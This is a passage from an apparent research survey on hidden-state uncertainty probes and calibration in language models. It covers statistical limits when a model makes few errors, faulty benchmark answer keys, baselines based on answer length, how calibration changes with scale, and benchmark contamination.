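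In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) find directions for uncertainty from words instead of errors. They collect terms that express doubt and terms that express certainty, sort them into four kinds of uncertainty, such as ambiguity and missing information, and calculate which direction in the hidden states makes each term more likely in the output. For each kind, they subtract the average direction for certainty from the average direction for doubt. The final score is how strongly the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning points along the resulting directions, multiplied by the average entropy of the token probabilities.

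Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, Braun and colleagues report that this score outperformed established methods and transferred to other data more reliably than estimators trained on graded answers. But like an entropy probe's score, it is not a probability. Weakening a model, by contrast, improves calibration but does little for ranking. A researcher could combine the two, for example by using the weakened copy's errors to convert the word-based score into a probability.

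Braun and colleagues also found that a model hesitated and lost confidence, even on simple questions, when they pushed its hidden states along their directions. This could be another way to weaken a copy. As with RMU, a probe trained on the copy's errors might just rediscover the direction the researcher added. That would do less harm here, because this direction already means something in the original model, while RMU's is random.

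## Testing a probe when few errors remain

Weakening a copy of a model produces errors that can be used to train a probe but not to test it, because a test has to show whether the probe recognises the original model's mistakes. A strong model makes few mistakes on the available questions, and some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key.

### Eight errors on GPQA Diamond

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra answers 96.0% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly, which leaves about 8 errors. That is its best score at any effort setting, so other settings may leave a few more. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* (2026) gives 96.3% and 96.1% for two settings, or between seven and eight errors. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because it is saturated (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026). Outside researchers can't read Astra's hidden states, but an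 open model with the same score would leave them the same number of errors.

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.8 on these answers. The AUROC gives each of the eight errors a weight of one eighth, so moving one error from the lowest confidence to the highest would lower it by 0.125, to 0.675.

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published the usual formula for the resulting uncertainty in 1982. For an AUROC of $A$, with $n_e$ errors and $n_r$ right answers, the standard error is

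$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_e-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_r-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_e\,n_r}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

$Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random errors both get a lower confidence than a random right answer. $Q_2$ approximates the chance that one random error gets a lower confidence than two random right answers. For $A = 0.8$, $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_2$ is 0.711. With 8 errors and 190 right answers, the standard error is 0.095, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.61, only a little better than guessing, to about 0.99, which is nearly perfect.

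The two approximations assume that confidence varies more among the errors than among the right answers. This is plausible on a saturated test, where confidence in right answers tends to be close to 1. If confidence varied more among the right answers, the two groups would swap places in the formula. The next table gives the result for both cases and for scores that follow two bell curves of equal width.

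| Errors | Right answers | Errors vary more | Equal bell curves | Right answers vary more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 190 | 0.095 | 0.079 | 0.061 |
| 80 | 1,920 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| 99 | 99 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.032 |

Adding more right answers barely reduces the standard error, which would still be 0.094 with eight errors and an unlimited number of right answers. At a 4% error rate, a researcher needs about 2,000 questions to match the precision of 198 questions at a 50% error rate. Running the model repeatedly on the same 198 questions produces more wrong answers, but mostly to the same few questions, so they add less information than errors on different questions would.

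Comparing two probes on the same answers removes some of the noise, but not enough to detect small gains. With eight errors, an improvement of 0.05 in AUROC could come from one error dropping below another 40% of the right answers. The standard error formula also fails when a probe ranks all eight errors below every right answer, because it gives 0 even though a ninth error could rank anywhere.

If the model makes no errors, there are no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare, so the AUROC is undefined. The test still gives an upper limit on the model's error rate. If the true rate is $e$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ answers is $(1-e)^n$, which falls to 5% when $e$ is about $3/n$ (the rule of three). For 198 answers without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 1.5%.

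The same rule applies to the answers that a probe accepts. A hospital that wants fewer than 1% errors among accepted answers needs to check about 300 of them and find no errors before it can be reasonably sure that the rate is that low.

### How the error rate changes the scores

AUROC doesn't depend on the share of wrong answers, but the other common measures do. For example, a probe might flag 20 of the 198 answers as doubtful, including six of the eight errors, and give each group a confidence equal to its accuracy, 0.70 for the flagged answers and 0.99 for the rest. The table compares this probe with one that flags the same shares of right and wrong answers on a test where half the answers are wrong. The second probe's confidence also matches the accuracy of each group.

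| Measure | Half the answers wrong | 4% of the answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, probe | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Brier, always 1 | 0.500 | 0.040 |
| Brier, best constant | 0.250 | 0.039 |
| Brier, probe | 0.132 | 0.031 |
| ECE, always 1 | 0.500 | 0.040 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Same share with random flags | 0.50 | 0.04 |

Always predicting 1 is clearly a bad strategy on the balanced test, but on the saturated test its Brier score is almost as good as that of the best constant. Its ECE on the saturated test is also below the common limit of 0.05, as it would be for any model with an accuracy above 95%.

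The useful probe catches three quarters of the errors, yet its Brier score is only 0.009 better than the score from always predicting 1. This difference has a standard error of about 0.0065, so the test can't show that the probe is better than a constant prediction.

ECE can also make a perfectly calibrated probe look miscalibrated on a small test. Suppose the probe's confidence is always close to 0.96 and its answers are sorted into ten groups of about 20. Each group would contain 0.8 errors on average, but the actual count must be a whole number, so the group's observed accuracy is usually 1.00, 0.95 or 0.90. The measured ECE would average about 0.035, barely better than the 0.040 from always predicting 1.

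A probe can also be well calibrated overall and still miss most errors. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-8B's attempts at hard mathematics problems, about 17% of which the grader marked wrong. On new problems, the probe had an ECE of only 0.024, but it gave a confidence of at least 0.5 to roughly 78% of the wrong attempts. Both can be true because right attempts were far more common. For example, if 80% of the attempts given a confidence of 0.8 are right, the probe is well calibrated at that level, but the 20% that are wrong still pass a cut-off of 0.5.

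Precision-recall measures change the most as errors become rare. If a probe separates right from wrong answers equally well on both tests, 91% of its flags are correct on the balanced test and 30% on the saturated one. An AUPR-Error of 0.3 could therefore be excellent on one test and worse than random on another. If right answers are the class to detect, flagging answers at random gives a precision of 0.96 on the saturated test. Comparing these scores across models therefore requires knowing each model's accuracy.

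### Errors in the answer key

Suppose an answer key marks 960 of a model's 1,000 answers as right, but 20 of the key's entries (2%) are wrong. A model this accurate probably answers nearly all of those 20 questions correctly, and the key marks nearly all of these correct answers as wrong. About 20 of the 40 answers marked wrong, which serve as the negative examples, are then correct. If the model's measured accuracy were 70%, the same 20 faulty entries would affect at most 7% of the 300 negative examples.

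These false errors conceal a good probe. If they get the same confidence as other right answers, each one ranks below a random right answer half the time. With a share $f$ of false errors among the negative examples and a true AUROC of $A$, the measured value is

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-f)A + \frac{f}{2}$$

If half the answers marked wrong are actually right, a perfect probe would have a measured AUROC of only 0.75, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.8 would score 0.65. Faults in the answer key can also make a probe look better than it is. For example, if the faulty questions are ambiguous, the model may be uncertain about them, and the probe's score then rises because it detects ambiguity.

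In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) measured how common such faults are. They gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several leading models of the time and checked by hand every question that at least one model appeared to get wrong. Of 3,662 questions, they removed 662 that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed. More than half of these came from one set of questions about pictures, for which they also rewrote the answers. In the other 14 sets, they corrected 26 wrong answers. The six mathematics sets had 1,312 questions, of which they removed 76 and corrected 7.

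In most of the benchmarks, label noise explained more than half of the models' apparent failures. Real failures remained after cleaning, and on most tasks no model got every remaining question right. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. A probe should catch systematic errors like this, so a researcher can't dismiss the last few percent as noise.

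The method misses faulty questions on which every model agrees with the key, so the counts are minimums. In a probe test, this gap matters less for the negative examples, since the researcher inspects them all anyway, but it leaves wrong answers among those the key marks as right.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* finds suspicious questions without reading them. In it, Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks. Item response theory, which comes from human testing, describes how the chance of matching the key changes with ability. For a model of ability $\theta$, the chance is

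$$P = c + (d-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

$b$ is the question's difficulty, $a$ sets how steeply the chance changes, $c$ is the chance for a very weak model and $d$ is the chance for a very strong one. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$. They flagged a question if $d = 0$ fitted better, meaning that stronger models agree with the key less often.

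This flagged 874 of 19,164 questions. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions, which is still roughly 550 questions because that group is much larger. GPT-5.4 made these judgements after reading other models' arguments on both sides, so the percentages depend on its accuracy. When Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious questions themselves, they found that GPT-5.4 had detected many faults but had sometimes accepted the answer key when the question was subjective.

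Checking GPQA Diamond's answer key requires expert knowledge, so they assumed the key was correct and did not use GPT-5.4 to judge the benchmark. Their method flagged six of the 165 GPQA questions they tested. One asks which molecule has a particular symmetry, and most of the strong models that reject the key's answer choose triisopropyl borate. If the key were wrong on all six questions and Astra answered them correctly, they would account for six of Astra's eight apparent errors.

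Land and Bikel suggest another explanation, that weaker models guess on these questions while stronger ones settle on the same plausible wrong answer. Those would be confident errors, the kind a probe most needs to catch. Deleting flagged questions automatically could therefore remove the most valuable negative examples, so an expert has to look at them first.

A grader can mislabel answers even when the key is correct. Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, describes a grader that rejects "4.00" because the key has "4". Subhnil and colleagues had a grader that marked "true" as wrong when the key had "yes". In an experiment that used one supposedly wrong attempt per problem, the attempt was not confirmed to be wrong, because of grading faults, for 13.6% of the problems with Qwen3-4B and 20.3% with Qwen3-8B.

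Correcting the known faulty labels raised their probe's AUROC by at most 0.004. This is only limited reassurance, because the probe was trained on faulty labels and may have learned which kinds of answer the grader rejects.

Mistakes in the answer key can also hide a model's errors. Land and Bikel found one reward model (a model trained to score answers) that matched the key on 78% of the flagged preference questions, compared with 38% for its peers. They say the model may have been trained on the benchmark's data. If a language model has memorised a wrong answer from the key, the test counts that answer as right and penalises a probe for marking it as uncertain.

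Harder tests don't necessarily have more accurate answer keys. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 29% of the exam's answers in these subjects are wrong or misleading. Using tools, Astra scored 57.2% on the whole exam. If it did equally well in chemistry and biology, errors in the answer key could account for up to two thirds of its apparent errors there. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

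### Comparison with the length of the answer

Models often write more when a problem is hard, so the length of an answer can predict whether it is right. An after-answer probe may detect little more than this length in the hidden state. Researchers should therefore compare the probe with a classifier whose only input is the number of tokens in the answer.

Subhnil and colleagues went further with a classifier that used eleven features of the text, including the number and average length of its sentences and the position of the final answer. This classifier predicted whether an attempt was right with an AUROC of 0.78 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Qwen3-8B. The probe reached 0.81 for both. The gain was larger than chance would explain but smaller than 0.05, the minimum they had set in advance for concluding that a probe used information in the hidden states. When they removed the effects of five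 simple variables, including the attempt's length and the problem's difficulty, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72.

They also compared probes with a length rule on a different task, which was to find the step at which an attempt became unrecoverable. All the attempts were wrong. They restarted Qwen3-4B several times from various points in each attempt and recorded the share of restarts that still reached the right answer. The target was the first step from which this share stayed at or below 10%, and a prediction within two steps of it counted as a hit.

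The length rule places the target at a fixed fraction of the attempt's length, with the fraction fitted on other problems. Its hit rate was 44.6% on 818 attempts. Two probes, each trained with two sets of inputs and five random seeds, scored between 31.9% and 38.0%, below the rule in all 20 runs, even though their training data included some of these attempts. Both probes also scored below the rule in every run on the problems held out from one probe's training. A third probe, trained to identify the step, came closer on a different set of attempts, scoring 46.3% to the rule's 46.9%, but it did not beat the rule in any of its ten runs.

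The probes' 20 losses do not show that probes fail to recognise wrong answers, since the task included no right ones. They may not show that the hidden states lack information about the failing step either, because the target came from only a few restarts per point and, for about half of the attempts, the hidden state stored for the final step came from an earlier one. But without the length rule for comparison, a hit rate of 38% could have been mistaken for evidence that the probes had located the step.

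### Designing a test

A test needs an easy set and a hard set, with separate results for each, so that a probe can't score well just by recognising which set a question came from. If the model gets 96% of the easy questions right, about 2,000 easy questions would provide 80 errors. On the hard set, 200 questions are enough if the model fails about half of them. An AUROC of 0.8 would then have a standard error of about 0.03 on each set.

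People with relevant expertise should check every answer marked wrong, including whether the grader read it correctly, without seeing the probe's confidence. If 80 of 2,000 answers are marked wrong, this takes much less work than checking them all. They should also check a random sample of the answers marked right. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the error rate among answers marked right. That still allows about 19 hidden errors among the other 1,920 answers, compared with the 80 marked wrong.

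The results should include the Brier score and AUROC for the probe, for a constant prediction of 1, for the best constant prediction on each set and for a classifier that uses only length. If some questions have several attempts, the confidence intervals should come from resampling questions, not attempts, because attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Comparing two probes on the same resampled questions gives an interval for the difference between their scores. It also helps to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, following Subhnil and colleagues.

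The hard set must not be used to choose the layer, the amount of weakening, the temperature or when to stop training, because the test would then no longer measure how well a probe works when it is built without hard questions. Hager and colleagues' unlearning results may be slightly inflated for this reason.

If a researcher has 200 graded hard questions, it is better to test a probe trained on easy questions on them before using any for training. If the probe does badly, the researcher can train a new one on part of the hard set and test it on the rest. If there are no hard questions with known answers, the only option is to test the method on a weaker model that still makes plenty of errors, as Hager and colleagues did. Such a test shows how well the method works on that model, but not how well a particular probe will work on a stronger one.

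## Calibration as models and their training data grow

Larger models get more questions right, so a probe trained on a fixed dataset has fewer errors to learn from. Scaling up models and their training data affects calibration differently depending on whether the confidence comes from the model's token probabilities, the percentage it states when asked, or a probe.

### How accuracy alone improves the scores

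Calibration scores usually improve with accuracy, even if the model's confidence in right and wrong answers stays the same. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, work this out for two models, A and B, whose confidence averages $\mu_1$ on right answers and $\mu_0$ on wrong ones. If both models are overconfident at every level and their accuracies are $a_A$ and $a_B$, then

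$$\mathrm{ECE}_A - \mathrm{ECE}_B = (a_B - a_A)(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

For example, suppose both models have an average confidence of 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones. If the first model is 60% accurate and the second is 80% accurate, their ECEs are 0.31 and 0.13. The second model looks much better calibrated, but its average confidence on wrong answers is the same.

Yang and colleagues correct for this in several ways. One is to keep only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Another is to keep every answer but give the more accurate model's wrong answers extra weight until its weighted accuracy matches the other model's.

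They applied these corrections to a small and a large model from each of three families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS), ranging from 7 to 120 billion parameters. They measured confidence by asking for a percentage, by the probability the model gives to "true" when judging its own answer, and by agreement among ten answers. The corrections markedly reduced the larger models' calibration advantage. Depending on the measure and the correction, they reversed which model was better calibrated in 0 to 53% of comparisons. Much of the larger models' apparent advantage therefore comes from making fewer mistakes, although they are not reliably worse calibrated at equal accuracy.

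### Token probabilities before and after post-training

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models gave better-calibrated probabilities to the options of multiple-choice questions. But OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report showed that the model was well calibrated after pretraining, when it had only learned to predict text, and much less so after post-training had turned it into an assistant.

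*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same contrast in newer open models. The paper tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on MMLU. The table gives the results, with the post-trained models answering in their usual chat format.

| Model | Error rate, base | ECE, base | Error rate, post-trained | ECE, post-trained |
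|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.372 | 0.066 | 0.309 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.260 | 0.057 | 0.207 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.323 | 0.043 | 0.270 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.186 | 0.040 | 0.168 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.505 | 0.062 | 0.419 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.270 | 0.103 | 0.255 | 0.245 |

A model that always gave a probability of 1 would have an ECE equal to its error rate, and both post-trained Gemma models are close to this. In each family, the larger post-trained model has a lower ECE, but its error rate is lower by a similar proportion. The ECE is about 54% of the error rate for the smaller Llama and 53% for the larger one. For the smaller and larger Qwen3 models, it is 89% and 82%. Most of the improvement in ECE with size could therefore come from higher accuracy.

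This comparison assumes that the ECE covers only the chosen option. The paper describes it as covering all four options, but then Gemma 3 4B could not have a Brier score of 0.416 at its accuracy.

Post-training raised the average ECE by 0.131, and the chat format added another 0.027. Even when the token probabilities are poorly calibrated, the hidden states may still contain the information a probe needs, and the probe learns its own mapping from them.

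For longer texts, calibration seems to improve only slowly with model size. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) uses a base model's probabilities to compare how unpredictable the model's own writing is with how unpredictable human writing is. The difference, which is the calibration error, shrinks roughly as a power of model size. The study gives exponents of −0.33 for programming problems and −0.10 for stories, and reports that theory and measurement were fairly close. With these exponents, a model ten times as large would have about half the error on programming problems but about 80% of it on stories.

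### Stated confidence

Among small models, size hardly affects stated confidence. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every combination of model and task. ECE fell with size because larger models were more accurate, which brought their accuracy closer to their stated confidence. If stated confidence stayed at this level, further gains in accuracy would eventually make the model underconfident on easy questions.

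Larger models do show this pattern. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models using preregistered analyses. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test but underconfident on SciQ and on reading questions from a college admission test. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception. A researcher who checked only easy questions could therefore raise a model's confidence and worsen its calibration on hard ones.

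One of their tests, LifeEval, comes close to holding accuracy constant. The model is told a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and estimates how likely the guess is to fall within a certain number of years of the truth. Official life tables supply the true probability, and even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time. Five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored 54.2% on average, and six chat models scored 52.8%. But the reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. Greater size didn't bring the same improvement. Llama-3.1-70B had an ECE of 0.185, worse than the 8B version's 0.142, because its confidence was 12 points higher and its score only 5 points higher.

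LifeEval mainly tests whether a model can work out a probability from population statistics. Recognising a mistake in its own reasoning is a different task, and the evidence on whether reasoning helps with it is mixed. When Yang and colleagues compared models with and without extended reasoning, correcting for accuracy reversed the ranking in up to 65% of cases. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that longer reasoning can make a model with 8 billion parameters more overconfident. Without reasoning, a 70-billion-parameter model was better calibrated than the smaller one, with an ECE of 0.035, but it was not tested with reasoning because resources were limited.

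*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used 200 private questions, which limits the role of memorisation. Within each generation, the larger model had the lower (better) Brier score. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Flash-Lite did worse than older Gemini models, so newer models aren't always better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. Brier scores also reflect accuracy, so these results don't show how much the models' confidence estimates improved.

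### Probes for models of three sizes

Of these researchers, only Hager and colleagues compared probes across model sizes. They used the MMLU-Pro questions that their three models all answered correctly (780) or all answered incorrectly (656), so each model had an accuracy of 0.543. The base probe's Brier score rose from Llama-8B to Gemma-12B, and rose by a smaller amount from Gemma-12B to Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. The scores of the probes trained on weakened models stayed roughly level. Hager and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem may worsen with scale and that weakening the model will become more useful.

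On the full set of MMLU-Pro questions, the trend reverses, and the base probes' Brier scores fall from Llama-8B to Gemma to Phi-4. But the models' accuracy rises in the same order, which would lower the Brier score of any overconfident probe.

The rise at equal accuracy could come from average confidence alone. If the after-answer probes were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence was about 0.82, 0.93 and 0.94. At an accuracy of 0.543, probes that gave these values for every answer would score 0.33, 0.40 and 0.41, which matches the observed pattern of a large rise followed by a small one. For the before-answer probes, the same calculation gives 0.40, 0.43 and 0.31, so the largest model would do best. The calculation ignores how well the probes rank answers, but it suggests that the trend may depend on where the probe reads the hidden state.

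The models also come from three developers, so they differ in more than size, and 14 billion parameters is less than twice 8 billion. Another possible cause is the number of errors in the probe's training data. If the models' error rates on the 1,000 training questions were similar to those on ARC-Easy, the probes had about 71, 29 and 21 negative examples. These numbers also change a lot between the first two models and only a little between the last two. If the number of errors is the cause, a probe for Llama-8B trained with only 21 of its errors should become about as overconfident as Phi-4's.

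The filter distorts the comparison too. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that it probably keeps only the easiest and hardest questions. It also keeps Phi-4's errors at twice the rate of Llama-8B's, because many of Llama-8B's errors are on questions that another model got right. A probe may find these questions of middling difficulty the hardest to judge, so dropping them could make Llama-8B's score look better than it should. The weights that Yang and colleagues propose would avoid this problem. Matching Phi-4's accuracy to Llama-8B's would mean weighting each of Phi-4's right answers by 0.54 and each wrong one by 1.98.

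Memorisation may also differ between the models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), text from MMLU-Pro overlapped so much with the training data that the developers couldn't estimate how much this had raised Llama's score.

A stronger test would train the same probe on several sizes of one model family and use reweighting to compare them at equal accuracy. It should train the probe twice for each model, once with all the errors the model makes and once with the same number of errors for every model. Comparing the results would show whether larger models are harder to probe or only give the probe fewer errors to learn from.

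### Benchmark questions in the training data

As training data grow, they are likely to contain more benchmark questions. *PaCoST* (2024) defines contamination as training that has raised the probability of the answer $y$ to a benchmark question $x$:

$$P(y \mid x)$$

In a multiple-choice test, this probability helps determine which option the model picks and also serves as its confidence, so accuracy and confidence rise together.

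Suppose a model's confidence on new questions averages 0.85 and its accuracy is 0.60. On a calibration set that it has memorised, both might be 0.99. A researcher who used this set for temperature scaling would find nothing to correct, and the gap of 0.25 on new questions would remain. If the model had memorised only 30% of the set, the measured gap would be 0.175, which is still smaller than the gap on new questions.

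*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) judged 13.8% of MMLU questions to be contaminated. Contamination at that rate would lower the measured gap in this example only to about 0.22. But rewording questions reduced six models' accuracy by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 in law and in ethics. The models may therefore depend on familiar wording for more than 13.8% of the questions, although some of the reworded questions may have been harder.

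The closest experiment on contaminated calibration data is by Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*. They trained models to state a confidence with each answer. To make the training examples, they sampled many answers to each question and measured the share that agreed on an answer. They used graded questions to convert that share into a probability, then converted the probability into one of five phrases from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".

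The researchers applied this to two versions of T5, an older language model. FLAN-T5 had already been trained on questions from the calibration set, but they left the 15 tasks in the experiment out of Instruct-T5's training data. The table compares the stated confidence with a simpler measure based on average token probabilities.

| Model | Method | AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy of high-confidence answers |
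|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct-T5 | Stated confidence | 0.751 | 0.449 | 0.839 |
| Instruct-T5 | Token probabilities | 0.667 | 0.387 | 0.754 |
| FLAN-T5 | Stated confidence | 0.873 | 0.614 | 0.875 |
| FLAN-T5 | Token probabilities | 0.892 | 0.657 | 0.912 |

The model that had seen the data had better accuracy and ranking. Its token probabilities also outperformed the trained confidence, probably because they were already well calibrated on these familiar examples. Skipping the conversion to probabilities raised FLAN-T5's AUROC from 0.873 to 0.883 but made no difference for Instruct-T5. A correction fitted on familiar questions may therefore slightly worsen the confidence estimates.

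The experiment doesn't show how misleading a contaminated calibration set is on unfamiliar questions. It reports no ECE, and the test questions come from the same 15 tasks that FLAN-T5 trained on. The two models' training also differed in other ways.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted the answers to selected questions from seven benchmarks into a model's pretraining data. Accuracy on those questions rose with the number of repetitions, and the effect could fade as training continued. The experiment measured accuracy, but someone could use the same design to fit a probe or a temperature on the inserted questions and test it on other questions from the same benchmarks. Varying the number of repetitions would show how much exposure it takes to spoil a calibration set.

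*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) gives indirect evidence from fine-tuning. A model that had memorised too much had an ECE of 0.204, compared with 0.145 for a normally trained one. This result may not apply to pretraining, where a model usually sees each text fewer times.

*Mirage of Mastery* (2025) asked models whether they could do a task and then changed the task slightly. All the models changed their judgment in over 45% of cases, which the study attributes to memorised solutions. But unstable judgments would produce the same result without memorisation.

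*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated on ARC-Challenge and MMLU than on GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA, and describes this as a difference between older and more recent benchmarks. The models could have seen answers to the older benchmarks in training, but the paper suggests that differences in accuracy explain the result instead.

A practical check for memorisation is to compare a model's confidence on the original questions with its confidence on reworded versions, and *PaCoST* builds a statistical test on this idea. A clear drop in confidence on the reworded questions is a reason not to calibrate on the originals. Even without a drop, the model may have memorised the content well enough to recognise it in other words.

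### The supply of hard graded questions

Hard questions with known answers still exist for most models, although Hager and colleagues assume there are none. The best text-only score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 61.4% in September 2026. If the 61.4% accuracy held for all 2,500 of the exam's questions, about 965 answers would be marked wrong, compared with fewer than 100 in each of Hager and colleagues' training sets.

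Many of these could be errors in the answer key. If FutureHouse's estimate of about 29% for chemistry and biology held for the whole exam, up to 725 of the 965 apparent errors could be false. Even then, about 240 would be real. But real errors may run out. If scores kept rising at the same average rate, they would reach 100% in little more than a year, although mistakes in the answer key would probably keep them below that.

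New questions can supply more negative examples, but each example costs more as the model's accuracy rises. Hager and colleagues estimate that GPQA's 398 questions cost about $300 each. If a model gets 60% of such questions right, each negative example costs about $750. At 96%, roughly the best score on GPQA Diamond, it costs about $7,500. These figures assume that the price of writing a question stays the same, but questions that stronger models get wrong are likely to cost more.

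Long agent tasks, in which a model spends hours writing software or doing research, are another source of errors. A researcher can make the tasks longer or harder until the model fails about half of them. The main difficulty is then grading the results. If an expert needs an hour to check each one, a thousand labels take 1,000 hours. Automated tests are faster for programming tasks, but they can reject correct work or accept faulty work.

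These labels are also less informative. An agent may write many thousands of tokens but get only one label for the whole task, and it may have made the decisive mistake hours before the end. A task may also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge, such as a website it needs being down. A probe trained on such labels might predict which tasks are risky without recognising the moment one goes wrong.

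Open problems have no answer key, but people can sometimes check a proposed solution. Liang and colleagues mention that researchers have used language models to find counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when polynomial functions can be reversed. Anyone can check such a counterexample by calculation, and software can check a proof written in a formal language, so each attempt gets a reliable label. But almost every attempt at the hardest problems fails, so the probe's training data has too few correct answers rather than too few wrong ones.

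Answers to most uncertain questions in medicine or law can't be checked this way. An expert has to judge them, and experts may disagree on the hardest cases.
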